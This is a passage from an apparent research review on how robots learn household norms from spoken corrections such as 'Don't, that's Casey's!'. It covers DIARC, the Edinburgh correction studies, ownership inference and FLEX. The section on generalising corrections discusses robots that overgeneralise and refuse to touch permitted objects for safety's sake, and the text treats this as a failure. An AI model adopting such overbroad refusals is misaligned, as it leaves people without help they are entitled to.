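When the robot learned "handle", it added a sound, a dictionary entry and a fact about appearance, without changing anything it already knew. Scheutz and colleagues argue in their 2017 paper that another robot running DIARC could therefore copy these entries directly. This is harder with a neural network, because new learning can alter the weights that hold older knowledge.

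Robots can also share components. In one of the overview's demonstrations, two small humanoid robots, Dempster and Shafer, use the same belief memory and goal manager. The demonstration involves greetings and a command to stand up, not norms, but a rule stored in the shared memory would be available to both robots without copying.

The researchers leave open what happens when a transferred item contradicts something the second robot already knows. A household norm also may not apply elsewhere, as the rule about Casey's mug is useless in a house without Casey. And a rule that one robot misheard would spread as easily as a correct one.

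### Changing a plan or a skill partway through

People often state a rule when the robot is already in the middle of a task. Cantrell, Talamadupula and colleagues (2012), in *Tell me when and why to do it!*, showed that one sentence can change the actions available to a robot's planner during a mission. Their robot was searching rooms along a hallway for a red box, which stood in for an injured person, and it could plan to enter a room only through an open door. A person told the robot that if it was at a closed door and pushed the door one metre, it would be in the room.

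The language component split the spoken instruction into a condition (being at a closed door), an action (pushing it one metre) and a result (being in the room). Nobody had mentioned a room before, but the robot had stored the fact that every door leads to one, so it could work out which room the speaker meant. The robot added the new action to the planner's model, and the planner started again, now able to plan routes through closed doors.

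That sentence gave the robot a new option, whereas a prohibition takes one away. Cantrell and colleagues note that removing an action the current plan relies on is more complicated than adding one, because the planner must work out which goals depended on it. Their system avoids this analysis by replanning from scratch after every change, which would probably be good enough for a robot clearing a table.

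The main evidence is again a demonstration with one robot. The researchers also ran a pilot in which ten untrained people saw diagrams of the robot and told it how to get into rooms with closed doors. The system parsed seven of the ten instructions. Only half of the instructions included a recognisable condition or result, nobody said how far to push, and one person told the robot to push on every wall it found. The researchers concluded that the system was unlikely to work with completely untrained users. They thought this was acceptable for rescue teams, who can be trained, but it is a serious problem for a home robot.

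People also make mistakes when they teach, and they should be able to repair a skill without teaching it again. *Enabling Fast Instruction-Based Modification of Learned Robot Skills* (Frasca, Oosterveld and colleagues, 2021) describes a way for people to insert, delete or replace a step in a script, or a condition attached to it. In one demonstration, the instructor had forgotten to teach the last part of the squat and fixed it by telling the robot to "make sure you lower your arms after you stand up". In another, the robot refused to hand over a knife already in its gripper. Its script for picking things up did not specify that it would be holding the object afterwards, so the instructor had to tell it.

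Gaps like this one matter for prohibitions. If a person forbade that robot to hold Casey's mug, its check for forbidden states would still allow it to pick the mug up, because its software did not represent holding an object as a result of picking it up.

Frasca and colleagues checked their method on 50 randomly generated scripts, making nine random changes to each. All 450 results matched changes they had made by hand. As with the knife simulation, this shows that the software is correct but doesn't test whether people can use it. The four robot demonstrations had one instructor, who used a restricted set of sentences. In an online study, 31 people watched videos of three robot mistakes and picked a repair from a list, but didn't teach a robot themselves. Between 77% and 93% chose correctly, depending on the mistake. For each mistake, more than half said they would rather explain the repair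 in ordinary language than use a programming language or a graphical interface.

A separate list of prohibitions, which the robot checks before every action, avoids two problems with storing a norm as one of a script's starting conditions. If "the owner has agreed" were added to the script for picking things up, the condition would not cover pushing the mug. The robot would also still have an unrestricted way to pick things up, because the system keeps the original script when an edit changes its starting conditions.

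Frasca and colleagues also raise a problem they have not solved. Correcting one script can break another that contains it. If an exercise routine calls for repeated squats with the arms raised, correcting the squat to end with the arms lowered will spoil the routine.

### Explicit rules against learned behaviour

A robot can also learn to behave properly through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards and penalties. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) compared this approach with a learner that first extracts explicit rules. The rules came from demonstrations, not speech, but the study is useful here because it has a baseline, which the DIARC demonstrations lack.

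The setting was a simulated supermarket where shoppers could break norms by, for example, bumping into others, blocking the exit or leaving without paying. In the first experiment, the learner had to reach the shopping baskets. It watched 1,000 demonstrations and interpreted them very cautiously. If the demonstrators always took the same action in a given place, it treated that action as required. If their actions varied, it treated each one as permitted. It treated anything no demonstrator had done as forbidden. It then used trial and error only to choose among permitted actions.

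The learner had to decide what to do in 349 places, but 278 of them (80%) came with a required action, so it had little left to learn. Averaged over 100 runs, it reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of training, while an ordinary reinforcement learner took about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. In a separate experiment on a complete shopping trip, an ordinary learner committed more than 50 violations per attempt early in training. Scheutz and Little report that the constrained learner never broke a norm.

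The comparison makes the constrained learner look somewhat better than it should. It leaves out the training of the demonstrator for the basket task, an ordinary reinforcement learner that had already trained for 2,500 attempts with a penalty for each violation. A learner that may only repeat what well-behaved shoppers have done will also avoid violations almost by definition, as long as its actions always have the expected result, which the simulation guaranteed. A real robot that slipped or was bumped could end up somewhere no demonstrator had been, where its rules would forbid every action.

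Some of the "required" actions may also have been just the most efficient ones, as Scheutz and Little recognise. A spoken rule such as "Don't take Casey's mug" is less restrictive because it rules out only one action. The study is therefore good evidence that explicit constraints can prevent violations during learning, but it doesn't test whether people can supply them by talking.

### What the robot still needs from its programmers

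DIARC can learn new words, but only from the kinds of sentence its programmers have chosen. The lesson grammar printed in the 2017 paper includes patterns such as "this is" followed by an object and "I will teach you how to" followed by an action. Sarathy and colleagues had to add new patterns before the robot could learn that a knife is used for cutting. If a housemate says "Oi, not that one", the phrase matches none of these patterns. Robots that store rules as text don't need a hand-built grammar, because a language model can interpret almost any phrasing.

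One-shot learning also covers only what the instructor says. Scheutz uses the term "normative surroundings" for the principles of a task that the robot must follow even though its instructor may never mention them. Someone teaching a robot to clear the table is unlikely to tell it not to reach across a person who is still eating.

Every term in a rule also has to connect to something the robot can detect or look up. "Orange" was easy because DIARC already had a colour detector. But a mug's appearance doesn't show that it belongs to Casey, so the robot has to store ownership as a fact about that particular mug and later recognise the mug. If the family owns two identical blue mugs, a robot could know the correct rule and still take the wrong mug.

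## What does a robot learn from "don't do that"?

People who correct a robot often don't state their rule, so the robot has to infer it. Tan and colleagues give the example of someone objecting to a robot picking up Casey's mug. They divide the objection into three messages: an ownership claim (the mug is Casey's), a ban on one action with one object (don't pick up this mug) and a general rule (don't pick it up *because* it belongs to Casey).

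A robot that kept only the ban would leave the mug alone but might still take Casey's plate. If it kept only the ownership claim, it could identify the mug's owner but would have no reason to put the mug down. Other remarks convey only one kind of message. "This is my desk" claims ownership, "Don't throw this wallet away" bans an action, and "Don't touch dirty things" gives a rule. Tan and colleagues therefore gave their robot a separate store for each kind of message and ways to infer messages that people leave unsaid.

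### What the robot stores

The robot keeps its rules in a short notation:

forbid trash if ownedBy any

Here "trash" means throwing something away, and "any" stands for any person the robot knows about. Conditions can also refer to an object's colour or location. Rules in this system can only forbid actions, and the robot treats all other actions as allowed.

A second database holds bans and permissions for particular objects, including exceptions to general rules. For instance, the robot may be allowed to handle all of Blake's things except a favourite pencil. The third lists the probability that each person owns each object. The robot estimates these probabilities from the object's colour, how recently each person handled it, and its position, since things that lie together often have the same owner. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1 because people sometimes own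 things jointly.

If the robot is unsure who owns something, it is also unsure whether a rule applies. Suppose it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the only person it knows. The rule above then applies to the wallet with probability 0.75, and the robot will leave the wallet alone only if that probability is above a threshold its user has set.

### How single bans become a rule

To explain a new ban, the robot starts with the broadest rule, such as "never pick up anything". It then adds conditions, looking for a version that still covers the banned object but forbids as few permitted objects as possible. If the best version forbids few enough permitted objects, the robot adopts it.

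Suppose someone forbids the robot to pick up Casey's blue mug but lets it pick up a blue plate that nobody owns. The robot then prefers a rule against picking up Casey's things to one against picking up blue things, because the rule about blue things would wrongly forbid picking up the plate.

New permissions narrow a rule. If someone lets the robot take Casey's red cup, the robot looks for a small part of the rule that includes the cup and as few banned objects as possible. It might then remove Casey's red things from the rule and keep the rest.

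The robot can also narrow a rule that a person has stated outright. Someone who shouts "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it", but almost never means "Don't touch anybody's stuff!" Tan and colleagues base this on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which speakers leave out what is obvious from context but say so when they mean something more general. So if a stated rule conflicts with earlier permissions, the robot adds conditions to the rule, but it doesn't remove any.

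### Working out whose mug it is

A ban can also reveal who owns something, even if the speaker only says "Don't!" If the robot already knows that it must not pick up other people's belongings, it can infer that the mug probably belongs to somebody. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(Casey owns it | ban) = P(ban | Casey owns it) × P(Casey owns it) / P(ban)

Suppose the robot assigns a 30% chance to Casey owning the mug and, independently, a 20% chance to Blake owning it. The chance that neither owns it is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so before anyone speaks, the chance of a ban is 0.44. A ban is certain if either of them owns the mug. Once the robot hears the ban, the probability that Casey owns the mug therefore rises to 0.30 / 0.44, or about 68%, and the probability that Blake does rises to 0.20 / 0.44, or about 45%.

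The inference works only if ownership is the best explanation for the ban. If the robot also had a rule against picking up blue things, and the mug was blue, it would have expected the ban no matter who owned the mug. P(ban) would be 1, so the probability that the mug was Casey's would stay at 30%.

An unexpected ban can mean that the robot is wrong about who owns an object or that it is missing a rule. Tan and colleagues wanted the robot to weigh both possibilities together, but they had no principled way to set each rule's prior probability, so they used a rule of thumb. If more than 10% of the bans and permissions people have given conflict with the robot's rules, it looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its estimate of who owns the object. A bare rebuke can also fit several missing rules. *CRAFT* (2026) gives the example of "Not there", said of a glass that is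 both beside a laptop and near the edge of a table.

### How well the ownership robot learned

The main tests took place in simulation, with 20 coloured blocks. Three owners had five blocks each, and the other five belonged to nobody. The robot had to learn not to throw away anyone's blocks, not to pick up blocks belonging to one particular owner, and not to collect red blocks. Tan and colleagues gave it bans and permissions for some or all of the blocks, without stating any rules, and measured how often the rules it inferred gave the right answer, averaged over 100 trials.

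| What the robot knew about owners | Told about every block | Told about half | Told about a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners known for certain | 0.995 | 0.945 | 0.787 |
| Owners known with 40% to 80% certainty | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.761 |

A robot that assumed everything was allowed would score 0.583. With only a quarter of the information, the inferred rules still scored much higher, but they often meant something quite different from the real rules. This is unsurprising, since many different rules can fit a handful of examples.

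In a harder test, the robot began with no rules and no knowledge of owners. It had to collect all the blocks, or throw them all away, except where a rule forbade it. Wrongly acting and wrongly refusing both counted as mistakes. After each mistake, the robot received the right answer and, if ownership mattered, the owner's name. It averaged 6.30 mistakes per 20 blocks when collecting and 6.32 when throwing away. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would average 8.75 when collecting and 15 when throwing away.

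The improvement on the throwing-away task looks larger than it is, because 15 of the 20 blocks were off limits. A robot that refused to throw anything away would make only five mistakes, one for each block without an owner. That robot would make about 11 mistakes at collecting, so the learner still did better overall. But the learner was wrong about nearly a third of the blocks, which is too many for a home. Tan and colleagues expect a robot to do better when people also state rules, as they often do in conversation, but they didn't measure this.

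The paper also doesn't report figures for inferring owners from bans alone. In the test it does report, the robot learned the owners of half the blocks directly and predicted the rest. Its predictions were right about 90% of the time, whether or not it used Bayes' rule.

The evidence from a physical robot is a video of a Baxter clearing a workspace. When it tries to throw away a red object, a person says, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot gets all three messages from the remark and then avoids the other red objects, which it correctly predicts belong to the same person. Later it refuses a second person's order to throw away something it infers the first person owns.

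### Why a correction has to conflict with the action

Tan and colleagues treat "that's Casey's" as the reason for the ban. A principle developed by Mattias Appelgren and Alex Lascarides at the University of Edinburgh helps to justify this. In *Interactive task learning via embodied corrective feedback* (2020), they assume that a correction is true and contradicts some part of what it corrects. If one person says "Mary ate the last sandwich" and another replies "No, it was Tom", the second speaker denies that Mary ate it but accepts that somebody did. In their experiments, the corrections apply to physical actions.

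Similarly, if there were no norm against taking Casey's things, the mug being Casey's would be no reason to leave it alone. A robot that recognises the remark as a correction can therefore infer that such a norm exists, though not exactly what it covers.

In *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections*, Appelgren and Lascarides (2019) used this principle to teach a simulated agent rules and vocabulary at the same time. The agent had to stack ten coloured blocks in a tower. It didn't know the tower's rules or any colour words, and it perceived each colour only as three numbers for red, green and blue light. The colours stood in for harder concepts from warehouse packing, such as "heavy" and "fragile".

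When the agent broke a rule, a simulated teacher might say, "No, put red blocks on blue blocks." This sentence has two possible meanings:

- every red block must sit on a blue block: ∀x. red(x) → ∃y. blue(y) ∧ on(x, y);
- every blue block must have a red block on top of it: ∀y. blue(y) → ∃x. red(x) ∧ on(x, y).

Suppose the agent has just put block A on block B, and the teacher points at the tower to show that the problem is there. Only two situations would make the remark a sensible objection:

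| Rule the teacher has in mind | Block A, on top | Block B, underneath |
|---|---|---|
| Every red block sits on a blue one | red | not blue |
| Every blue block has a red one on top | not red | blue |

An agent that knows either the colours or the rule can use the correction to work out the other. If it has partial knowledge of both, it can improve both. Say it is 80% sure that A is red, thinks there is a 30% chance that B is blue, and has no prior preference between the rules. The correction leaves two possibilities. Either A is red, B isn't blue and red blocks must sit on blue ones, which has a weight of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, or A isn't red, B is blue and the other rule holds, which has a weight of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The agent can therefore be 0.56 / 0.62, or about 90%, sure that red blocks must sit on blue ones. It is now also about 90% sure that A is red, and the chance that B is blue has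 fallen to about 10%.

A robot that hasn't learned the colours yet considers both meanings equally likely, so it asks a question such as "Is the top block red?" From either answer, it can work out the rule and the relevant colours of both blocks.

Corrections teach words differently from instructions. A learner told "Put a red block on a blue block" can infer that the scene contains a block of each colour, whereas one told "No, that should be a blue block" can infer that the block in question is *not* blue. A prohibition can also supply positive examples, as Appelgren (2019) notes in *Teaching Agents Through Correction*. "No, don't put red blocks on blue blocks" implies that the learner has just put a red block on a blue one, so it now has an example of each colour.

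A teacher may also object to an action that breaks no rule yet. If every red block must sit on a blue one, putting a yellow block on the last free blue block leaves no place for a remaining red block. In these cases the teacher points at the red block that can't be placed instead of the tower.

### Learning from the whole sentence or only from "no"

Appelgren and Lascarides (2020) compared three agents to find out how much the words in a correction helped. The first used the whole correction. The second used only the "no" and the pointing, from which it could usually learn only that blocks coloured like A should not go on blocks coloured like B. The third only avoided repeating a corrected move within the same problem. Each agent faced 50 problems under one set of rules, and the researchers repeated this with 50 sets of each type. The table gives the average number of mistakes over the 50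 problems.

| Rules to learn | Whole correction | Only "no" and pointing | No lasting learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule about a pair of colours and one limit on how many blocks of a colour a tower may hold | 15.1 | 75.1 | 200.4 |
| Two rules about pairs of colours | 25.7 | 100.0 | 241.8 |
| Three rules about pairs of colours | 38 | 126 | 288 |

The agent that used the whole sentence made between a fifth and a third as many mistakes as the one that heard only "no". It also had other advantages, because it could ask about colours and the researchers had programmed in the link between each type of sentence and its possible rules. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that people should give a robot a reason when they correct it.

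The agents also differed in what they learned. In a 2019 test with a single rule, the language-using agent learned that rule in a form a person could read. The agent that heard only "no" learned 25 rules about unnamed colours such as "C15". To change its behaviour later, a person would have to work out what each of these rules meant.

Recent work outside robotics supports this. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) distinguishes feedback that only contradicts a learner's current guess from feedback that also names the requirement the guess violated. On one task, the paper's method for using named requirements succeeded 73% of the time with 20 attempts and 86% with 60. Prompted language models given the same feedback reached at most 42% and 48%, so a learner also needs a good way to use the reasons it hears.

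Appelgren and Lascarides found that an agent can also learn from silence. If the teacher objects to every mistake, silence means the last move was acceptable. With two rules, learning from silence cut the average number of mistakes slightly, from 23.6 to 22.3. References to earlier corrections helped more in some cases. When both meanings of "put red blocks on blue blocks" applied at once, remarks such as "No, that is wrong for the same reason" reduced mistakes from 17.7 to 11.8, because the agent could tell from them which rule it had broken again.

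### When the teacher misses a mistake or speaks too late

The simulated teacher in these experiments objected immediately to every mistake. Someone making breakfast will be less attentive. If a housemate looks up a second late, the robot may have let go of Casey's mug and picked up a plate, so "Don't, that's Casey's!" will seem to be about the plate.

Appelgren and Lascarides (2021), in *Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections*, tested agents with a teacher who sometimes failed to correct a mistake and sometimes corrected a move that was fine. One agent assumed every correction was right. When the evidence became contradictory, it ignored everything it had heard in that problem and moved on to the next. In a significant number of cases, it never learned the task and acted almost at random. Another agent treated the link between the teacher's objection and a mistake in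 its last move as probabilistic. It made more mistakes than it would have with a perfect teacher, but it avoided these complete failures.

The researchers told the second agent exactly how often the teacher made errors, which a household robot wouldn't know. The two agents did equally well when the teacher's only fault was failing to notice that a move had left a block stranded. Every correction they heard was still right, so the missing ones only slowed their learning. Misplaced corrections are therefore probably a bigger problem for a household robot than missing ones.

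### When speakers correct themselves

"No" can also mean that the speaker chose the wrong words. Someone who says "Get the mug. No, sorry, get the plate" is correcting the request, and the robot should not conclude that mugs are forbidden. In *Do this instead*, Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues (2022) extended the Tufts architecture DIARC to handle such corrections.

The robot first has to recognise when a new instruction replaces the old one. "Pick up a box from the white table", followed by "Pick up a box from the blue table", would normally mean two boxes, but adding "actually" to the second sentence means the speaker wants only the box from the blue table. The researchers took eleven such cues from a collection of recorded dialogues, including "no", "sorry", "wait", "oops", "I mean" and "actually". Because people also use these words in other ways, as in "Wait for me to give you the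 block", the robot checks that the new sentence is structured like the speaker's previous one.

The right response depends on how far the robot has got:

- *While it is still learning a task.* A person teaching it to fetch a block says, "First, approach the Beta desk. Actually, approach the Alpha desk." The robot drops the mistaken step from the script. Otherwise it would learn to set off for the wrong desk, stop and turn round every time.
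- *While it is acting but has changed nothing.* The robot is driving to the Alpha desk to fetch a block when it hears, "Actually, use the Beta desk." It stops and looks for the part of the original order that the new words can replace. "The Beta desk" is a location, so it replaces "the Alpha desk", and the order to fetch a block still stands.
- *After it has changed something.* The robot has put a soda on a plate for one meal when the person asks for a different meal without soda. It compares the facts it believes about the world with those the new goal requires, and finds that the soda is in the way. It takes the soda off the plate before it starts on the new meal.

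In another demonstration, a person replaced the grapes in a meal with fries after the robot had started with the peanut butter. Both versions of the meal included peanut butter, so the robot left it on the plate and changed only the rest of its plan.

Undoing an action matters for norms as well. If the robot has already lifted Casey's mug when it hears the objection, stopping will leave it holding the mug, and the speaker almost certainly wants it put back. Thierauf and colleagues acknowledge that some actions can't be undone. A robot can't unbreak a mug, for example, or take back something it has said.

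Newer robots with learned controllers have a further reason to retrace their steps. In *RoboThink* (2026), a language-using agent corrects the instructions it gives to such a controller. Correcting the instruction was often not enough once the robot had started a different task, because the controller could do the corrected one only from certain positions. In one set of tests, where the original instruction had two objects swapped, rewriting it and retracing the robot's movements raised success from 52% to 88%.

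Thierauf and colleagues tested whether people interpret corrections as DIARC does. They showed 30 people pictures with written instructions and asked them to click on what they thought the speaker wanted. Their choices matched DIARC's in 997 of 1,080 cases, or 92%. Agreement was lowest, at 79%, for pairs such as "Move down" and "Move up instead", where it is unclear whether to go back to the start before moving up. Some questions contained no correction, which made agreement easier, and DIARC received a list of the objects instead of having to detect them. The study is good evidence that DIARC's interpretations are sensible, but it doesn't show how often a robot would reach those interpretations in a noisy room.

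A household robot would need to combine this with the methods for learning norms. The Tufts system is designed for cases where the speaker made the error, so it replaces a goal and stores no norm. The Edinburgh agents are designed for cases where the agent made the error, so they always look for a rule. Appelgren acknowledges that a real robot would have to predict which kind of remark it was hearing. If it guessed wrong, it could learn a rule against mugs because someone had misspoken, or fail to learn a rule about Casey's mug because it took the objection for a change of plan.

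### Remarks made while the robot is working

*Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs* (Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two language models interpret remarks made during a task. Four of the researchers gave a virtual robot 484 instructions and other remarks as it did chores in a simulated home. The robot paused after every action so that they could interrupt, for example to say that the cup it had picked up for coffee was dirty and needed washing first. The models had to translate each remark into a sequence of robot actions, given the objects in view or already mentioned and the progress of the current plan.

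With five similar examples in the prompt, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini matched the intended sequence exactly 67% of the time, and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-4B did so 59% of the time. Remarks made partway through a plan were harder:

| When the person spoke | gpt-5-mini | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| After the robot had successfully finished a task | 75% | 67% |
| Partway through a plan, after a successful action | 55% | 58% |
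| Partway through a plan, after a failed action | 42% | 33% |

The older model that the researchers used to collect the data made a typical error after the robot had picked up an egg. The person said, "actually take it to the pot", and the model's new plan began by picking up the egg again.

Writing out the rest of the old plan was part of the difficulty. The models could use a single label that meant "carry on from where you stopped". Without it, and with ten examples in the prompt, accuracy on interruptions after a successful action fell from 50% to 24% for gpt-5-mini and to 21% for Qwen3-4B. Designers can therefore make interruptions easier for the model to handle by having ordinary software track the unfinished plan, so that the model only has to interpret the new remark.

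These figures probably underestimate what language-model robots can do now. Stoyanchev and colleagues deliberately chose small models that could respond quickly and cheaply, and stronger ones have appeared since. Their scoring was also strict. Picking up the wrong one of two potatoes counted as a complete failure, and gpt-5-mini scored only 88% even when the prompt included the correct answer. On the other hand, the people giving the instructions had built the system and knew what the robot could do, so ordinary users might have been harder to understand. The two interruption categories had only 77 remarks between them, so the differences between the models there are uncertain.

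Even a robot that interprets "don't" correctly may move incorrectly. Some robots use one model to turn images and words directly into movements, and *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) points out that their training demonstrations come with instructions about what to do, such as "pick up the hamburger". Negative instructions, by contrast, can leave several actions open. The researchers reuse the existing demonstrations by pairing each negative instruction with the positive instructions that would satisfy it and with the one it rules out. For a robot clearing breakfast, "Don't take Casey's mug" would be matched with "take the plate" and "take the bowl", and contrasted with "take Casey's mug".

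## How far should a robot generalise a correction?

Suppose a robot reaches for a mug, hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" and takes the plate instead. It has obeyed for the moment, but the next morning there will be other things on the table, and it must decide which of them the remark covers. It may overgeneralise, applying the correction to cases the teacher did not mean it to cover, and refuse to touch any cup again. It may also generalise too little and reach for the same mug the next day.

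A single correction can't determine how far the robot should generalise, because many rules are consistent with it. All five rules below forbid what the robot was about to do, but they differ on almost everything else.

| Possible rule | Casey's mug tomorrow | Casey's plate | Blake's bowl | A mug nobody owns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave this mug today | take | take | take | take |
| Leave Casey's mug | leave | take | take | take |
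| Leave Casey's things | leave | leave | take | take |
| Leave anything that has an owner | leave | leave | leave | take |
| Leave all mugs | leave | take | take | leave |

More evidence would narrow the list of possible rules. The ownership robot built by Tan and colleagues relies on permissions to narrow its rules, so a single ban would leave it with the broadest one. It could ask how far the ban applies, but people would tire of a robot that asked after every remark.

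People also notice a rule that is too narrow more easily than one that is too broad, because the robot reaches for the mug again and somebody objects. When the rule is too broad, the robot does nothing, and nobody sees a mistake to correct. The housemates find four mugs on the table every morning and may never connect them with a correction one of them made in March. So a robot that always takes the broad reading to be safe, as young children often do, may keep making the same mistakes for a long time.

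### What a push teaches

Researchers have worked out the problem most precisely for corrections without words. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, studied people who push a robot arm while it is carrying a cup. Most robot arms give way while someone pushes them and then go back to their planned path. Theirs treats the push as evidence that its reward function is wrong. It works in four steps:

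1. The robot plans a path ξ that maximises θ · Φ(ξ). Here Φ(ξ) lists the path's total score on each feature, such as closeness to the table, and θ holds the weights.
2. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, keeping the start and end fixed. It takes the result, ξ′, as the path the person wanted.
3. It shifts each weight by the difference between the two paths: new θ = θ + α(Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)), where α sets the size of the step.
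4. It plans again with the new weights and finishes the task that way.

A push changes the weights on the robot's features as well as its current path, so the correction also affects later tasks. If someone pushes the arm closer to one table, it will also move closer to the next table. How far the correction generalises depends on the features. A robot with a feature for "distance from laptops" will apply the correction to other laptops, and one with a feature for "distance from electronics" will apply it to phones as well.

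Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, tried this robot and one that returned to its path. They used less force and spent less time correcting the robot that learned. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.10, compared with 1.70 for the other robot.

The trouble is that people can't push a jointed arm in exactly one respect. Suppose the robot is carrying a full mug too high and somebody presses the arm down. The mug gets closer to the table, as intended, but it also tilts and swings towards the person. With α = 1, the robot could update its weights in two ways:

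| Feature | Change caused by the push | Weight before | After updating all weights | After updating one weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the table | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uprightness of the mug | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Distance from the person | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The robot that updates everything has learned to carry the mug lower, but it now also gives much less weight to avoiding coffee spills and collisions with people. Somebody will have to push it again to undo these two unintended changes.

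Bajcsy, Dragan and two colleagues proposed the alternative in a 2018 paper, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018) summarises. The robot assumes that the person wants to change one feature at a time, so it updates only the feature that the push changed most. This rule of thumb can backfire. If the push had tilted the mug by 0.6, the robot would have learned only to tilt mugs.

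Losey and colleagues compared robots that updated every weight after a correction with robots that updated only one, both in simulation and with people. A simulated person who pushed perfectly taught both robots equally well. A clumsier simulated person, who tended to pull the cup towards their own body, had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight and 3.56 when it updated one.

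The results with twelve real people were more mixed. In one task the arm carried a cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both features were wrong, updating one weight at a time produced final weights closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, this method preserved the angle better but learned the height less well. In both tasks the robot made fewer changes in the wrong direction, but correcting it didn't take people significantly less time or force. Participants said they had less to undo, although they knew which method they were using, which may have influenced their answers. Interpreting a correction narrowly seems to keep the robot from learning things the person didn't intend, but it can also make the robot learn the intended change less well.

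These experiments involved preferences about how to carry a cup, and nobody was enforcing a rule that a community shares. Other weights can always outweigh a given weight, so weights are a poor way to store a rule like "never take that". The problem of accidental content does carry over to norms. Casey's mug may also be blue, half full and close to the edge of the table. A robot that changed its response to all these properties after one rebuke would soon avoid blue things.

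The robot also needs a feature that captures the reason for the correction. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that a robot usually assumes one of its candidate explanations is correct. If it has no concept of ownership, it will attribute the objection to the mug's colour or position. Tracking its uncertainty won't help, because the true explanation isn't among the candidates. They propose that the robot learn less from a correction that none of its candidates explains well, which prevents a false lesson but still leaves the robot without the true explanation.

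### Letting words set the scope

Words can supply the missing feature. The method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, which its developers call FLEX, uses a language model to edit the robot's list of features after each correction. Say a robot carrying coffee hears "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX makes up to three edits, in this order:

- *Add.* If no existing feature captures the complaint, the language model names a new one, distance from the laptop, and writes the code to compute it.
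- *Generalise.* The model guesses the purpose behind the correction and broadens the feature to other objects that fit, here to all electronics.
- *Mask.* It removes features that don't matter for this task, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. The researchers first tested FLEX on a 9-by-9 grid, where a simulated robot had to avoid hot appliances or dangerous ground. They gave the robot feature lists with different faults and scored its behaviour from 0 (the worst possible path) to 1 (the best).

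| Method | A feature was missing | A feature was too narrow | All three edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Starts with a long list and removes features | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Asks the language model for a new list in one step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The method in the third row used the same language model, GPT-4o, so the gain came from making the model treat scope as a separate question. A newer model might not need this as much.

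In a second test, a simulated arm received five corrections in a row, with different objects around it each time. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it. The other methods got worse with more corrections, partly because they picked up irrelevant features. Twelve people then typed their own corrections. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the method that only adds features on performance, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended consequences. Only the difference in understanding was significant when they compared FLEX with the method that starts with a long list.

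These are good results, but the tests suited a language model's guesses because the things to avoid fell into natural groups: hot appliances, electronics, flammable objects and fragile objects. The developers acknowledge that FLEX's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. A language model given "Don't, that's Casey's!" would probably extend the rule to Casey's other belongings, and in most homes it would be right. But if Casey minds only about the mug, because it was a present from a grandmother, the model would be overgeneralising. FLEX also ignores what a correction conveys about degree. "Stay even further away from the laptop" has no effect, because it names a feature the robot already has.

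### What the moment of a correction adds

The timing of a correction is also evidence of how widely it applies. If a housemate watches the robot stack Casey's plate and objects only when it reaches for the mug, the rule probably doesn't cover all of Casey's things.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested whether a robot can use this kind of evidence. They had 120 people supervise an arm that put shaped blocks into holes of matching colours. The arm sometimes headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one, and participants could grab it whenever they liked. They made 3,585 corrections. The researchers trained one model to infer the intended hole from where people grabbed the arm and which way they first moved it, and another to infer it from when they stepped in.

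At the start of a correction, combining the location and timing models gave a better estimate of the goal than either did alone, as long as the data left out corrections from the last tenth of the movement. With those included, the combination did worse than location alone. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go of the arm, because people usually let go very near the hole. So timing helps a robot guess early what somebody wants, but in this simple task it did not make the final lesson more precise, and a robot needs that precision to judge how far a correction should apply.

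*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), a follow-up on part of the same data, makes more use of the moments before a correction. It turns each of 876 corrections into a set of comparisons. One kind ranks the movement the person imposed above the one it replaced, and the other ranks each moment before the intervention slightly below the one that preceded it. The first kind was particularly good for inferring the goal. The second was better for predicting when someone would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, against 1.2 for the first. A model that used both did well at both tasks, and did not do significantly worse with people who were not in its training data.

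Comparing only neighbouring moments worked better than ranking every earlier moment above every later one. An objection is much stronger evidence about the last thing the robot did than about everything that led up to it. If someone objects to how a household robot handles a mug, the robot shouldn't conclude that its work had been getting worse the whole time it was clearing the table.

Neither study used the inferences to control a robot, and neither involved norms. The timing of a correction also depends on things other than the rule. In earlier work that Wang and colleagues describe, people tended to intervene sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent. An early "don't" might therefore reflect how competent the robot seems more than where the boundary lies.

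### Correcting the room instead of the robot

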